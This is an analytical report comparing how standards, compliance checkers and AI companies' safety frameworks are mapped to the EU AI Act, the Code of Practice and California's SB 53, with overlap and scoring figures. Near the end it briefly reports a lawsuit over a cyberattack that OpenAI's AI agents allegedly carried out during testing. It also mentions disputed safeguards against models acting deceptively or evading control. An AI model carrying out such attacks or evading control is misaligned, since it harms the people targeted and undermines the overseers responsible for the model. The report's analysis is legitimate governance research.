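### Which standards address the duty to manage risk?

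Three reports link standards to the AI Act's requirement for a risk management system, now Article 9. In *AI Standardisation Landscape*, Nativi and De Nigris (2021) surveyed standards from several bodies for the JRC, using the Commission's original proposal for the Act. In *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation Landscape Update*, another JRC team, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), examined eight documents from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) while the Act was still being negotiated. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI, 2025) mapped its own publications to the final Act.

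Nativi and De Nigris published three mappings in one report. They based an overview table and the longer lists in an annex mainly on the standards' abstracts. They then reviewed the full text of 22 ISO/IEC and ETSI documents, using a keyword search followed by an expert check. In this review, they divided the risk management duty into six parts and gave a standard credit for each part for which it contained at least one matching passage, so a score of 0.83 means a match for five of the six.

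Soler Garrido and colleagues used a different scoring method, in which two experts reviewed each document separately and then agreed on a score of up to 1, meant to approximate the breadth of its coverage multiplied by the depth. The researchers don't report how much the experts disagreed before they conferred.

| Mapping | Documents linked to risk management | How fully they address it |
|---|---|---|
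| Nativi and De Nigris, overview | 20, from ISO/IEC, IEEE, ETSI and the UN's telecommunications agency | No score |
| Nativi and De Nigris, annex | The same 20 and five more, including ISO/IEC 23894 | No score |
| Nativi and De Nigris, full-text review | 10, all from ISO/IEC | 0.83 for five, including ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001; 0.33 for one; 0.16 for four |
| Soler Garrido and colleagues | Seven, all from IEEE | 0.56 for two; 0.38 for three; 0.20 for one; 0.12 for one |
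| ETSI, Article 9 entry | TR 103 305, TR 104 030, TS 102 165-1 and TR 103 935 | No score |

Comparing the lists directly gives very different amounts of overlap:

| Lists compared | Documents in common |
|---|---|
| 2021 overview and 2021 annex | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| 2021 annex and 2021 full-text review, counting only documents that received a full-text review | 3 of 11 (27%) |
| IEEE documents in the 2021 annex and the 2023 report | 0 of 11 |
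| ETSI documents in the 2021 annex and ETSI's 2025 entry | 0 of 15 |

The 27% is better evidence of a contradiction than the two zeros, because the same authors produced both lists in the same report, with the same draft of the law. The main change was that they read the standards in full. Three documents that then scored 0.83, including ISO/IEC 42001, were missing from the annex's list for risk management. That list did include ETSI's SAI 003, which scored zero, and ISO/IEC 4213, which matched only one of the six parts.

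Some differences within the 2021 report look more like editing errors. The overview puts ISO/IEC 23894 under quality management and not under risk management, even though the standard's title describes it as guidance on risk management. The annex puts it under risk management and not under quality management. Nativi and De Nigris also say their first mapping kept every expert's opinion without trying to resolve disagreements. A standard could therefore appear under a duty because one expert put it there, and a reader can't tell which links had wider support.

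### The IEEE documents

Differences in scope partly explain why the IEEE lists don't overlap. The 2021 annex linked four IEEE documents to risk management, but Soler Garrido and colleagues reviewed none of them, so their report doesn't contradict those links. However, the annex did include six of the seven documents that their report later linked to risk management, and it placed all six under other duties.

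A fairer comparison uses the seven IEEE documents that appear in both reports and all the duties that both teams considered. It counts technical documentation and record-keeping as one duty because the 2021 annex combines them. For these documents, the annex contains 17 links and the 2023 report contains 33. They share 13 of the 37 distinct links, or 35%.

A lower threshold for recording links in the 2023 report doesn't explain most of the disagreement. The 2023 team may have recorded weaker links, since it gave scores as low as 0.06. But removing every score below 0.25 leaves 24 links in the 2023 report, of which 10 also appear in the annex. The overlap is then 10 of 31, or 32%.

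Access to the texts probably explains more. In 2021 the JRC relied on public descriptions of the IEEE standards because it didn't have the complete documents. For example, it linked IEEE 7000, a process for dealing with ethical concerns during system design, to documentation and record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and quality management. After reading the standard in full, the 2023 team scored it for risk management, data governance and transparency, the only topic on both lists.

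IEEE 7010, on measuring how AI affects human well-being, is an even clearer case because it was published in 2020, so both teams assessed a finished standard. The 2021 annex links it only to human oversight, while the 2023 report links it to risk management (0.38) and quality management (0.12). The 2023 team left out duties that a document covered only slightly, so it may have found a slight connection to human oversight but left it out. Even so, the two reports disagree on which duty the standard mainly supports.

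These figures aren't a reliability test. Both teams worked at the JRC, and Soler Garrido had commented on the 2021 report, which would tend to raise agreement, while the difference in access to the texts would lower it. An overlap of about a third is at least a reason to be wary of relying on mappings made from abstracts.

### ETSI's own list

The other comparison with no overlap is between the JRC's mapping of ETSI standards and ETSI's own. In 2021, the JRC annex linked 11 ETSI documents to risk management. ETSI names four documents in its entry for Article 9, and none of them is among the 11.

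Scope matters more than changes to the law's text, which probably aren't the cause. Nativi and De Nigris selected standards specifically about AI, which would exclude general cybersecurity documents such as TR 103 305, a set of security controls, and TS 102 165-1, a method for analysing threats. ETSI has also replaced several of its earlier AI documents since 2021. By contrast, the 2021 proposal and the final Act both require providers to establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system, and both describe it as a continuous process covering the AI system's whole life.

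These explanations account for the four new documents better than for the disappearance of all 11 old ones. ETSI warns that it may have overlooked relevant standards, so the absence of the old documents doesn't show that it considered and rejected them. The report also treats its newer standards inconsistently. A separate table links seven of the 13 principles in TS 104 223, on baseline security for AI, to Article 9. The main entry for Article 9 omits TS 104 223, so a reader who checked only that entry would miss the document with the most explicit links to the article.

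The two organisations also differ on which kinds of document to include. Soler Garrido and colleagues used criteria that excluded technical reports, because these contain no requirements that a company could conform to. Three of ETSI's four documents are technical reports (the "TR" in their names), so only TS 102 165-1 would remain under the JRC's criteria. A mapper could resolve this difference by stating whether the table shows useful reading or possible proof of compliance.

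A more serious question is how much of Article 9 the documents address. ETSI writes that applying the TR 103 305 controls "addresses all the lifecycle aspects requested". That may be right for cybersecurity risks, but Article 9 also covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A hiring system can be secure against attackers and still discriminate against applicants. ETSI cautions elsewhere in the report that conforming to a linked document may not fully achieve an article's intent. The link is reasonable under the loose rule but not the strict one.

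### The same standard with and without testing

The clearest contradiction about the extent of coverage concerns ISO/IEC 23894. The 2021 full-text review matched the standard to five of the six parts of the risk management duty. The only unmatched part concerned children's access to the system, so testing was among the five. Soler Garrido and colleagues, however, find that the standard lacks the scope, procedures and metrics needed to test an AI system as part of risk management. They also find that it focuses on risks to organisations and contains mostly guidance.

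Both teams assessed an unpublished version of the standard, which may have changed between their reviews. More likely, they were asking different questions. Under the 2021 method, a passage that mentions testing is enough for a match, but a provider needs more than that to carry out the tests that Article 9 requires. This is the same difference between the loose and strict rules, but here the loose rule produces a score of 0.83, which a hurried reader could take to mean that the standard meets 83% of the requirements.

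The same method gave ISO/IEC 42001 the full score of 1 for quality management. This seems to conflict with the Commission's later view that the standard doesn't match the system the Act requires. But the JRC had assessed a draft of the standard against the proposed Act, so the two statements are about different versions of both documents. The JRC had also split the duty into two parts, and the score showed only that the draft had something relevant to each, not that it ensured full compliance.

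### How many requirements does the AI Act have?

Coverage figures are also difficult to compare because mappers divide the Act into different numbers of items. Nativi and De Nigris counted 24 in the requirements for high-risk systems and the duty to manage quality, but their results grid has columns for only 23, omitting the one on systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Butt and colleagues counted 37 items, Schnitzer and colleagues 87, and The Art of Service 43.

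One missed item lowers a coverage figure by 4.2 percentage points on the shortest of these lists, more than three times as much as on the longest. Swapping denominators can't correct for this, because the lists cover different parts of the Act and split them by different rules.

The Art of Service, a vendor, offers more than 306,000 links across 686 frameworks and advertises them with the line "Stop Paying Consultants to Read Spreadsheets". For the AI RMF and the AI Act, it gave coverage figures of 86% from the framework to the Act and 56% in the other direction. Its pages are marketing material and weak evidence about the law, but they show how such figures are presented to customers.

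It is unclear which document each percentage describes. The vendor counts 72 items in the AI RMF and 43 in the Act, so 86% could mean that the framework addresses 37 of the Act's 43 items, or that 62 of the framework's 72 items have a counterpart in the Act. Likewise, 56% could be 40 of 72 or 24 of 43. A company that wants to know how much of the Act it has dealt with could therefore conclude either 86% or 56%.

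After a later review, The Art of Service counted only 11 of the Act's 43 requirements as covered, or 26%. If the total was also 43 before the review, the vendor removed at least 13 requirements from the covered group, and as many as 26 if the original figure for the Act was 86%. A drop this large suggests that the vendor changed what it counts as coverage, for example by no longer accepting links between provisions that only share a subject. It now tells customers that mappings are "judgements, not text printed in either standard", but saved copies of the earlier page would still show the much higher figure.

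Butt and colleagues' figure of 91.9% and the vendor's estimate measure different things. The 91.9% concerns Butt and colleagues' own catalogue, which they built partly from the Act, so a high figure is expected. The vendor measured how well one existing document addresses another, which is a harder test.

### Compliance checkers

Unlike crosswalks, which link two documents, compliance checkers take a user's description of an AI system and report which parts of the AI Act apply to it. Their designers have to make similar judgments about what each article covers and which facts matter.

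Tao and colleagues found 45 checkers in September 2025 and selected 12 for study. They ran the eight that use questionnaires on six identical scenarios:

- an employer that uses emotion recognition at work, which the Act prohibits
- a provider of software that screens CVs, which is high-risk
- an online shop with a chatbot, which has transparency duties
- a provider of a general-purpose AI model
- a company that uses an email spam filter, which has minimal risk
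- a developer of a model used only for research, which the Act doesn't cover

The study by Tao and colleagues produced 48 reports. Some differences between the reports could come from how the researchers turned each scenario into answers to each tool's questions. They give examples of conflicting risk categories but don't report how often the tools agreed.

Their best example is a question about biometrics. The Act's ban on real-time remote biometric identification applies to law enforcement use in public places. TRAIL ML's checker includes those conditions in its question, but the TÜV Risk Navigator asks only about "real-time biometric identification" and classifies any system with this feature as prohibited. A private company could answer both questions truthfully and have its system classified as prohibited only by the TÜV tool. To avoid this result, it would have to select "none of the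 practices mentioned". Both tools apply the same Act, so this is a true contradiction, and the TÜV tool's broader question is the wrong one.

A chatbot-based checker contradicted itself. Given the same prompt, it wrongly classified a system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and correctly classified it as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5, both older OpenAI models. In another conversation, it changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The second answer was right, but a tool that changes its answer when a user objects could also abandon a correct one.

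The tools also cover different parts of the Act. Tao and colleagues checked which of 18 articles each of the 12 tools covers. Ten tools cover the prohibited practices (Article 5) and the rules for deciding what is high-risk (Article 6). Only four or five cover each of Articles 9 to 15, the detailed requirements for high-risk systems. The six questionnaires that adapt their questions to the user's answers cover none of those seven articles.

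Two checkers with almost the same name cover largely different articles. Of the 12 articles on high-risk systems that the researchers looked at, the checker from a non-profit organisation covers five and the one from the company ARQNXS covers seven. Together they cover 11 articles, and only Article 6 appears in both. The non-profit's tool concentrates on who has which duties and on registration, while the ARQNXS tool covers risk management, data and documentation.

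Much of this difference comes from the tools' purposes. If a tool is designed only to classify systems as "high-risk" or not, it would be unfair to call omitting data governance (Article 10) an error. But a user who sees no mention of Article 10 may conclude that there is nothing to do.

Differences over who has to act are harder to justify. All eight questionnaire tools report a risk level and a list of obligations, but only four determine the user's role. The Act sets different duties for a provider, which develops a system, and a deployer, which uses it. Without that distinction, a report for an employer that bought a CV screener could list the software company's duties and omit the employer's.

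The reports also vary in how firmly they state their conclusions. Tao and colleagues measured the share of sentences that contain hedging words, using a standard list of 213 cues. The share averaged 65%, ranging from 34% for the TÜV tool to 92% for one from Statworx, with the European Commission's checker at 83%. The Statworx reports average just over three sentences, so hedging one more sentence would raise a report's share by about 30 percentage points.

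A low hedging score isn't necessarily good. The TÜV tool hedged the least, yet it was the one that treated real-time biometric identification as prohibited regardless of who uses it. Hedging is sometimes accurate, since a tool often lacks facts that would settle the question. Tao and colleagues suggest that a report should state its current conclusion, name the missing fact and explain how the answer would change. Crosswalks could do the same for links that depend on a disputed reading.

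The coverage results are the consensus of two annotators, who published no agreement statistic. The large gaps, such as ten tools for Article 5 against four for Article 15, would probably remain if a few entries changed. The comparison between the two similarly named checkers depends on only a dozen entries for each, so a second pair of annotators could reach a noticeably different result.

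## How consistently are AI companies' safety policies judged against legal duties?

A frontier safety framework is harder to judge against the law than a technical standard is, because the company that wrote it chose how firmly to commit itself. A mapper has to decide whether a sentence in the framework covers the subject of one of the Code of Practice's numbered measures, and then whether the sentence binds the company to do what the measure requires. Two mappers who agree on the subject can still disagree about how binding the sentence is. They may also disagree about the legal effect of a match. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) states that the Code carries a presumption of conformity, while *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) states that it does not.

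Researchers have assessed AI companies' safety policies in detail but have rarely asked whether a second team would reach the same verdicts. Most evidence on consistency comes from comparing what different groups wrote about the same documents.

### One measure and four risks

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, published tables that set measures from the Code beside summaries of the companies' frameworks. One row concerns known risks. Under Measure 2.1, providers that sign the Code must follow a structured process for identifying systemic risks, and must always include four: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Institute found no public framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Its entries for the other five companies come down to this (xAI's CBRN entry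 is from a neighbouring row):

| Company | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Included | Emerging category, under evaluation | Autonomous AI research | Considered and left out |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological under research | Tracked | AI self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy under research | Not listed |
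| Google DeepMind | Included | Included | AI research included; misalignment exploratory | Included |
| Meta | Chemical and biological only | Included | Not listed | Not listed |
| xAI | Biological and chemical weapons | Offensive cyber capabilities | Included | Deceiving users listed as a concerning tendency |

The Institute doesn't say whether any company meets the measure, so readers have to judge for themselves. They could credit OpenAI with three of the four risks on a lenient reading, but only with cyber offence on a strict one, because OpenAI was still researching nuclear and radiological threats and a model that speeds up AI research isn't necessarily out of control.

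Anthropic consulted experts about highly persuasive models and concluded that this capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. The consultation is evidence of a process for identifying risks, which the measure requires. But the exclusion is hard to reconcile with the measure's list of risks that signatories must always identify.

None of this shows that either company breached the Code. The OpenAI and Anthropic documents date from April and May 2025, before the Commission published the final Code, and a company can cover a missing risk in another document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 partly as a public summary of its framework under the Code, lists all four risks.

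### 780 scores and no agreement statistic

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the organisation SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, depending on how fully the framework addresses the criterion. The weighted totals run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

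Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from a proposal that adapts risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. They note that some criteria resemble provisions in the Code, but leave a mapping between the two to future work. Their totals, such as Anthropic's 34%, therefore aren't rates of compliance with the Code.

The choice of criteria can reverse a ranking. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 63% and Google DeepMind 43% for classifying known risks, crediting OpenAI for dividing autonomy risks into subcategories. They also observe that only Google DeepMind covers all four risk areas they suggest. Someone scoring the same documents against Measure 2.1, which makes four risks compulsory, would probably rank Google DeepMind first.

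One researcher first scored three of the four parts of the assessment (risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, and risk treatment), and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more researchers then reviewed every score, and the team kept revising "until disagreements were minimal". In describing their method, they give no agreement statistic and don't say how many scores the reviewers changed.

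The design couldn't have produced a proper agreement score because each framework got only one initial score per criterion, which reviewers then checked, leaving no independent scores to compare. The review also missed at least one inconsistency. In one passage Amazon gets 10% for having a management risk committee, and in another it gets 0%.

Stelling and colleagues publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores. This is far more than most crosswalks offer, and it lets a company or regulator challenge a particular judgment.

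SaferAI also helped to write one of the 12 frameworks, that of G42, which works closely with the government of the United Arab Emirates. G42 came third overall with 24% and second on governance with 38%. It scored 90% on at least five criteria, including its risk committee and external audits. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection, and the high marks needn't be favouritism, since an organisation that believes in risk committees will both recommend them and reward them. For the same reason, G42's score is weak evidence of what an outsider would think. Having someone outside SaferAI score that one framework would have been a simple precaution.

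### Is Meta's framework better than Google DeepMind's?

Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. They report that AI Lab Watch, a website that rates AI companies' safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Google DeepMind also ranks above Meta in the Future of Life Institute's safety index.

Stelling and colleagues reply that the assessments measure different things and so don't contradict each other. They scored only the commitments in a company's framework, whereas the others also counted things like safety research and published information about models. They read Meta's framework as more explicit about modelling risks and monitoring models after release, and Google DeepMind's as relying more on optional wording.

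This is a reasonable explanation for most of the gap in Meta's scores, since a company can write a fairly explicit policy and do little else. But the total scores alone can't confirm the explanation. That would require comparing scores on only the AI Lab Watch criteria that concern frameworks.

The order of the two companies in the SaferAI table hardly needs explaining, because they are only about three quarters of a point apart, judging by the rounded scores for the four parts. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, moving one score from 25% to 50% would change a company's total by about 0.4 points, so two such changes would close the gap. The order also depends on how the parts are weighted. Stelling and colleagues count all four equally, but if risk treatment counted double, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8% to 21.0%. By contrast, almost no plausible disagreement about individual scores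 would close the 26-point gap between Anthropic and Cohere.

The reply also doesn't cover cases where two groups read the same passage differently. xAI's August 2025 framework sets out five critical steps in developing biological or chemical weapons. Stelling and colleagues treat this as the industry's leading practice and the only published risk model in any framework. The Future of Life Institute describes the same five steps but objects that xAI doesn't combine them into specific risk scenarios. This difference could affect whether xAI is judged to meet Measure 3.3 of the Code, which requires providers to use predefined scenarios when they model risks.

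Unknown risks are another example. The Institute quotes Google DeepMind's promise to "continue to assess whether there are other risk domains" that could cause severe harm. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 10% for identifying unknown risks, and wrote that none describes an explicit intent to discover new categories. This disagreement is partly about labelling. Their criterion focuses on open-ended testing, and they credited Meta's workshops on new threats under a different heading, monitoring after release. A promise with no method may well deserve only 10%, but a reader who had only the Institute's table could easily conclude that Google DeepMind had dealt with unknown risks.

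### A rubric for independent graders

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed a scheme that could produce the missing evidence. It has seven criteria:

- credibility: whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it
- robustness: whether it allows for uncertainty
- feasibility: how hard the commitments are to meet
- compliance: how likely the company is to keep them
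- empowerment: whether the people responsible have the power to act
- transparency: whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them
- external scrutiny: whether third parties examine the framework

The rubric makes these criteria more concrete with 21 indicators, and graders mark each criterion from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). Alaga and colleagues warn that many criteria are hard to measure objectively, which could make scores inconsistent, and that graders may struggle to tell the six grades apart. An E means a framework "minimally satisfies" a criterion and a D means it "partially satisfies" it, so some disagreement seems inevitable. Graders will probably agree least about compliance, because they have to predict a company's behaviour to grade it.

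Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to use the rubric. In a survey, outside researchers would grade the frameworks, and if they worked separately, their agreement could be measured directly. In a Delphi study, participants would grade the frameworks, discuss their reasons in a workshop and then revise their grades, so only the first grades would be independent. In an audit, a third party would see confidential information and interview key staff. An auditor might therefore judge compliance much better than an outsider, but one audit produces only one opinion.

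The paper's table of sample grades for five unnamed frameworks only illustrates the format. Stelling and colleagues list the rubric among proposals whose creators didn't apply them, and mention no later survey, Delphi study or audit based on it. Even a successful trial of the rubric would be indirect evidence about the Code, because none of the seven criteria covers whether a framework meets a particular measure.

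### What does "as appropriate" commit a company to?

Suppose a company writes in its framework that it will seek outside review of its safeguards "as appropriate". One scorer reads this as a promise of outside review, with some freedom over when and how, and gives it 50%. Another gives it 10%, seeing no promise because the company could decide that review is never appropriate. Both have read the sentence correctly, but they treat discretion differently, so they will disagree in the same way wherever the phrase appears.

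Stelling and colleagues' rule is to score optional wording lower than a firm commitment, but their description of the scale doesn't fix how much lower, and the rule is hard to apply evenly. For example, G42 promises to seek expert advice on its assessments of capabilities and safeguards. Under a criterion on outside checks of safeguards, they gave G42 25% and pointed out that the promise applies only "as deemed appropriate". Under external audit, they quoted the promise without that qualification and gave 90%. The 90% may rest mainly on G42's separate commitment to annual audits, but someone who read only that passage would think the promise about expert advice was firmer than it is.

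Small changes in wording can change a score. In an earlier version of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it "will" update its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is acceptably safe. In the later version, it wrote that it "may" update them if monitoring shows a need. Stelling and colleagues lowered the score for monitoring safeguards, partly because of this change. Another scorer could argue that under either version the company would update its safety cases only when necessary.

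Scorers can also disagree about whether a firm promise requires anything specific. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". The commitment is not optional, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, calls this standard "super vague" and objects that it would fit any level of dangerous capability.

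Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the same policy requires and which it only allows or encourages. They concluded, in the words of their title, that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 38% for risk treatment, the second-highest score of the 12. Both results can be right, because a policy can describe many safeguards in detail without obliging the company to use any particular one. This difference is crucial for a legal mapping, because describing a safeguard is enough for a link to a measure that requires safeguards under the loose rule but not under the strict one.

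### The Code needs interpreting too

A mapper can't solve the problem by penalising every vague word in a company's policy, because the Code contains similar words. Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" risk scenarios, and Measure 8.2 "appropriate" resources for the people who manage risk. A company that copies such a word into its framework may match the Code exactly and still lose marks from a scorer who dislikes discretion. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation, makes a related complaint in its *GPAI Code of Practice* analysis. It thinks that letting each provider define "acceptable" risk for itself leaves too much room for interpretation.

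The European Commission has acknowledged that parts of the Code need clarifying. Its report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, almost three months after enforcement began, examines how to interpret Commitment 8, which concerns who at a provider is responsible for managing systemic risk. The report finds the greatest need for clarification in Measure 8.1, which requires providers to define and allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

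The report interprets Measure 8.1 using the standard legal methods, which look at its ordinary wording, its context and related law, and its purpose. It also considers general principles of EU law, such as proportionality, and practice in other safety-critical industries. It then sets out priorities and a detailed checklist for the measure. Mappers would probably agree more often if they all used the checklist, though a court could still read the measure differently.

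Anthropic's May 2025 policy shows why the measure is hard to apply. It created a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves model training and deployment decisions and oversees how the company carries out the policy. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether this person makes the risk decisions or advises on and challenges them. One mapper could reasonably file the role under risk ownership and another under support and monitoring. If the second mapper found no other risk owner, they would report a gap where the first saw none.

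Others close to the Code have been careful too. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting wrote two sets of answers to common questions and an explainer, which an unofficial *Code of Practice* (2025) website reproduces. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, released an example framework based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter, but warned that it might not fully adhere to the Code. Since METR did not guarantee a match even for a framework based on the Code, a mapper should be cautious about declaring one for a policy that a company wrote for other reasons.

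### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. How a company's policy is read is therefore a legal question in California. This slightly changes the mapper's task from comparing a policy with a law to comparing a company's conduct with its published framework.

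In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model the company treated as High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this level also requires safeguards against the model acting deceptively or evading control, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

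OpenAI replied that those safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI also called its own wording "ambiguous", according to Nolan's (2026) Fortune report, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

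*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published in the AI Lab Watch newsletter before the dispute over this model began, lists safeguards against misalignment among the consequences of High cyber capability, at least for large-scale use inside the company, but qualifies this with "probably". This reading favours the Midas Project, though the "probably" gives some support to OpenAI's claim that the text was unclear.

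Even under OpenAI's interpretation, mappers can still disagree about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists this among capabilities for which the company was still developing evaluations. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment, and concluded that the model hadn't shown the capability. For cybersecurity, it had used a more cautious rule, applying the High safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. A mapper who applied that rule to autonomy could reach the opposite verdict from the same test results.

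The second dispute, in September 2026, concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet SB 53 and the EU Code. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune that the Midas Project alleged at least three violations that year. Three releases since May had come without the risk tiers that the framework describes: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied.

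Forlini describes the framework as a commitment to give each new model a tier from one to three in all four risk categories. The framework itself is less definite. In it, OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and sets out no tiers for that risk. But elsewhere it says, without that qualification, that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. A reader who takes the qualified sentence as the general rule could find no clear breach, while another could hold OpenAI to the unqualified one. OpenAI may also have assigned the missing tiers internally without publishing them in its reports on the models.

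The dispute depends partly on a crosswalk between OpenAI's two frameworks. OpenAI had assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under the Preparedness Framework, and it argued that the newer framework explains how those practices align with legal requirements. The link is strong for cyber offence, where the definition of Tier 2 repeats most of the definition of High almost word for word, so a reader could work out at least a minimum tier from the published level. It is much weaker for loss of control, which, as the Midas Project points out, is not a category in the Preparedness Framework. That framework does track AI self-improvement, which the newer one treats as one source of loss of control, but the newer tiers also cover autonomy and the ability to deceive.

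Neither report describes an official ruling on who was right, and in February the state attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. A court may eventually consider a related question, because in November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack that the company's AI agents carried out during testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". But the statutes on its first page concern unfair competition and public nuisance, so the court could decide the case without settling what SB 53 requires when a company's framework has two plausible readings.

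## What happens when a compliance claim rests on one team's mapping?

Under the AI Act, a company's own crosswalk from ISO/IEC 42001 has no legal force. Article 40 gives a presumption of conformity only for the duties that a cited harmonised standard covers, and ISO/IEC 42001 isn't such a standard. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the final Act.

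If a provider has a presumption of conformity, an authority that doubts its system must find fault with the standard or with how the provider applied it. Otherwise, the provider has to show that its work satisfies each duty. A private crosswalk can be part of that case. Annex IV of the Act requires a provider that hasn't applied harmonised standards to describe what it did instead and list the other standards it used, so the crosswalk could go into the technical file. But the crosswalk is only an argument, and an authority can reject any link in it. For some biometric systems, Article 43 also lets the provider assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. Otherwise, it must bring in a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has approved to assess products.

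BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared ISO/IEC 42001 with six of the duties in Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Its table lists no counterpart for three of them: a strategy for regulatory compliance, the reporting of serious incidents, and communication with authorities. The other three have partial counterparts. Those for data management are controls in Annex A, which an organisation can select or leave out. A crosswalk could therefore correctly link such a control to the Act, but a certified company might not have it. BSI sells the standard that fills these gaps and so has an interest in finding them, though the Commission has reached a similar conclusion.

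### The crosswalk inside a harmonised standard

Every harmonised standard needs its own crosswalk, usually in an annex known as Annex Z. The committee that drafts the standard also drafts the annex. EY's *The Annex Z* (2024), a set of training slides for these committees, explains the rules. For each legal requirement, the committee has to indicate whether the standard covers it fully, partly or not at all, or whether the requirement doesn't apply, and which clauses cover it. The committee can't cite the scope section or passages that only give information, because a company can't conform to either. It also normally can't cite a test method without the requirement that the test is meant to check.

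These rules are close to the strict rule for links, and the table they produce is much more informative than a list of clause numbers. The annex contains no requirements. It lists the clauses a company must follow to obtain the presumption. The presumption begins only when the Commission cites the standard, and it may not cover every clause.

Outside experts review the annex along with the rest of the draft, under a system that the consulting firm EY runs for the Commission. They check, among other things, which legal requirements the standard is intended to cover and whether it sufficiently satisfies them, according to *The functioning of the HAS system* (2023) by CEN-CENELEC, the two European organisations that write most of these standards. A committee can request up to four reviews of one standard as the draft matures. CEN-CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)* bars the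 reviewers from drafting the standard or helping the committee reach consensus, so that they don't review their own work. The Commission considers their reports but decides for itself whether to cite the standard.

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the first standard to come through this process for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC announced its publication in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 in the Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard can therefore claim a presumption of conformity with the quality management duties it covers.

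Some sellers didn't wait for the citation. Almost three months before it, on 23 July, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) described the British edition as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The description was also too broad, because a quality management standard covers how a provider organises its work, and a provider can do that well and still sell a system that isn't accurate enough to satisfy Article 15.

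### How often do reviewers reject these annexes?

According to CEN-CENELEC, reviewers found only 19% of the drafts they assessed from August 2022 to early May 2023 compliant, averaged across all product sectors. Most of the other reports found the draft non-compliant. These findings are not final refusals, since a standard that fails at one stage can pass at the next.

Annexes are a common reason for failure. In EY's analysis of 636 reports from October 2023 to June 2024, reviewers found that the annex didn't properly relate the legal requirements to the standard's clauses in 268 cases (42%), and that the annex was too vague to use without interpretation in 156 (25%). The first fault made up 13% of all critical findings on early committee drafts and 17% at the last confirmatory review, so committees don't seem to fix it reliably along the way. Drafts do improve overall. EY's chart appears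 to show that reviewers asked for compliance-related changes or redrafting in about 93% of reports on committee drafts and 61% of reports before the final vote.

These figures are more direct evidence than the medical coding studies because they concern crosswalks between standards and law, but the laws cover things like machinery and protective equipment rather than AI. The figures measure whether a reviewer thought the annex was right. Nobody had a second committee draft the same annex, so they don't measure reliability.

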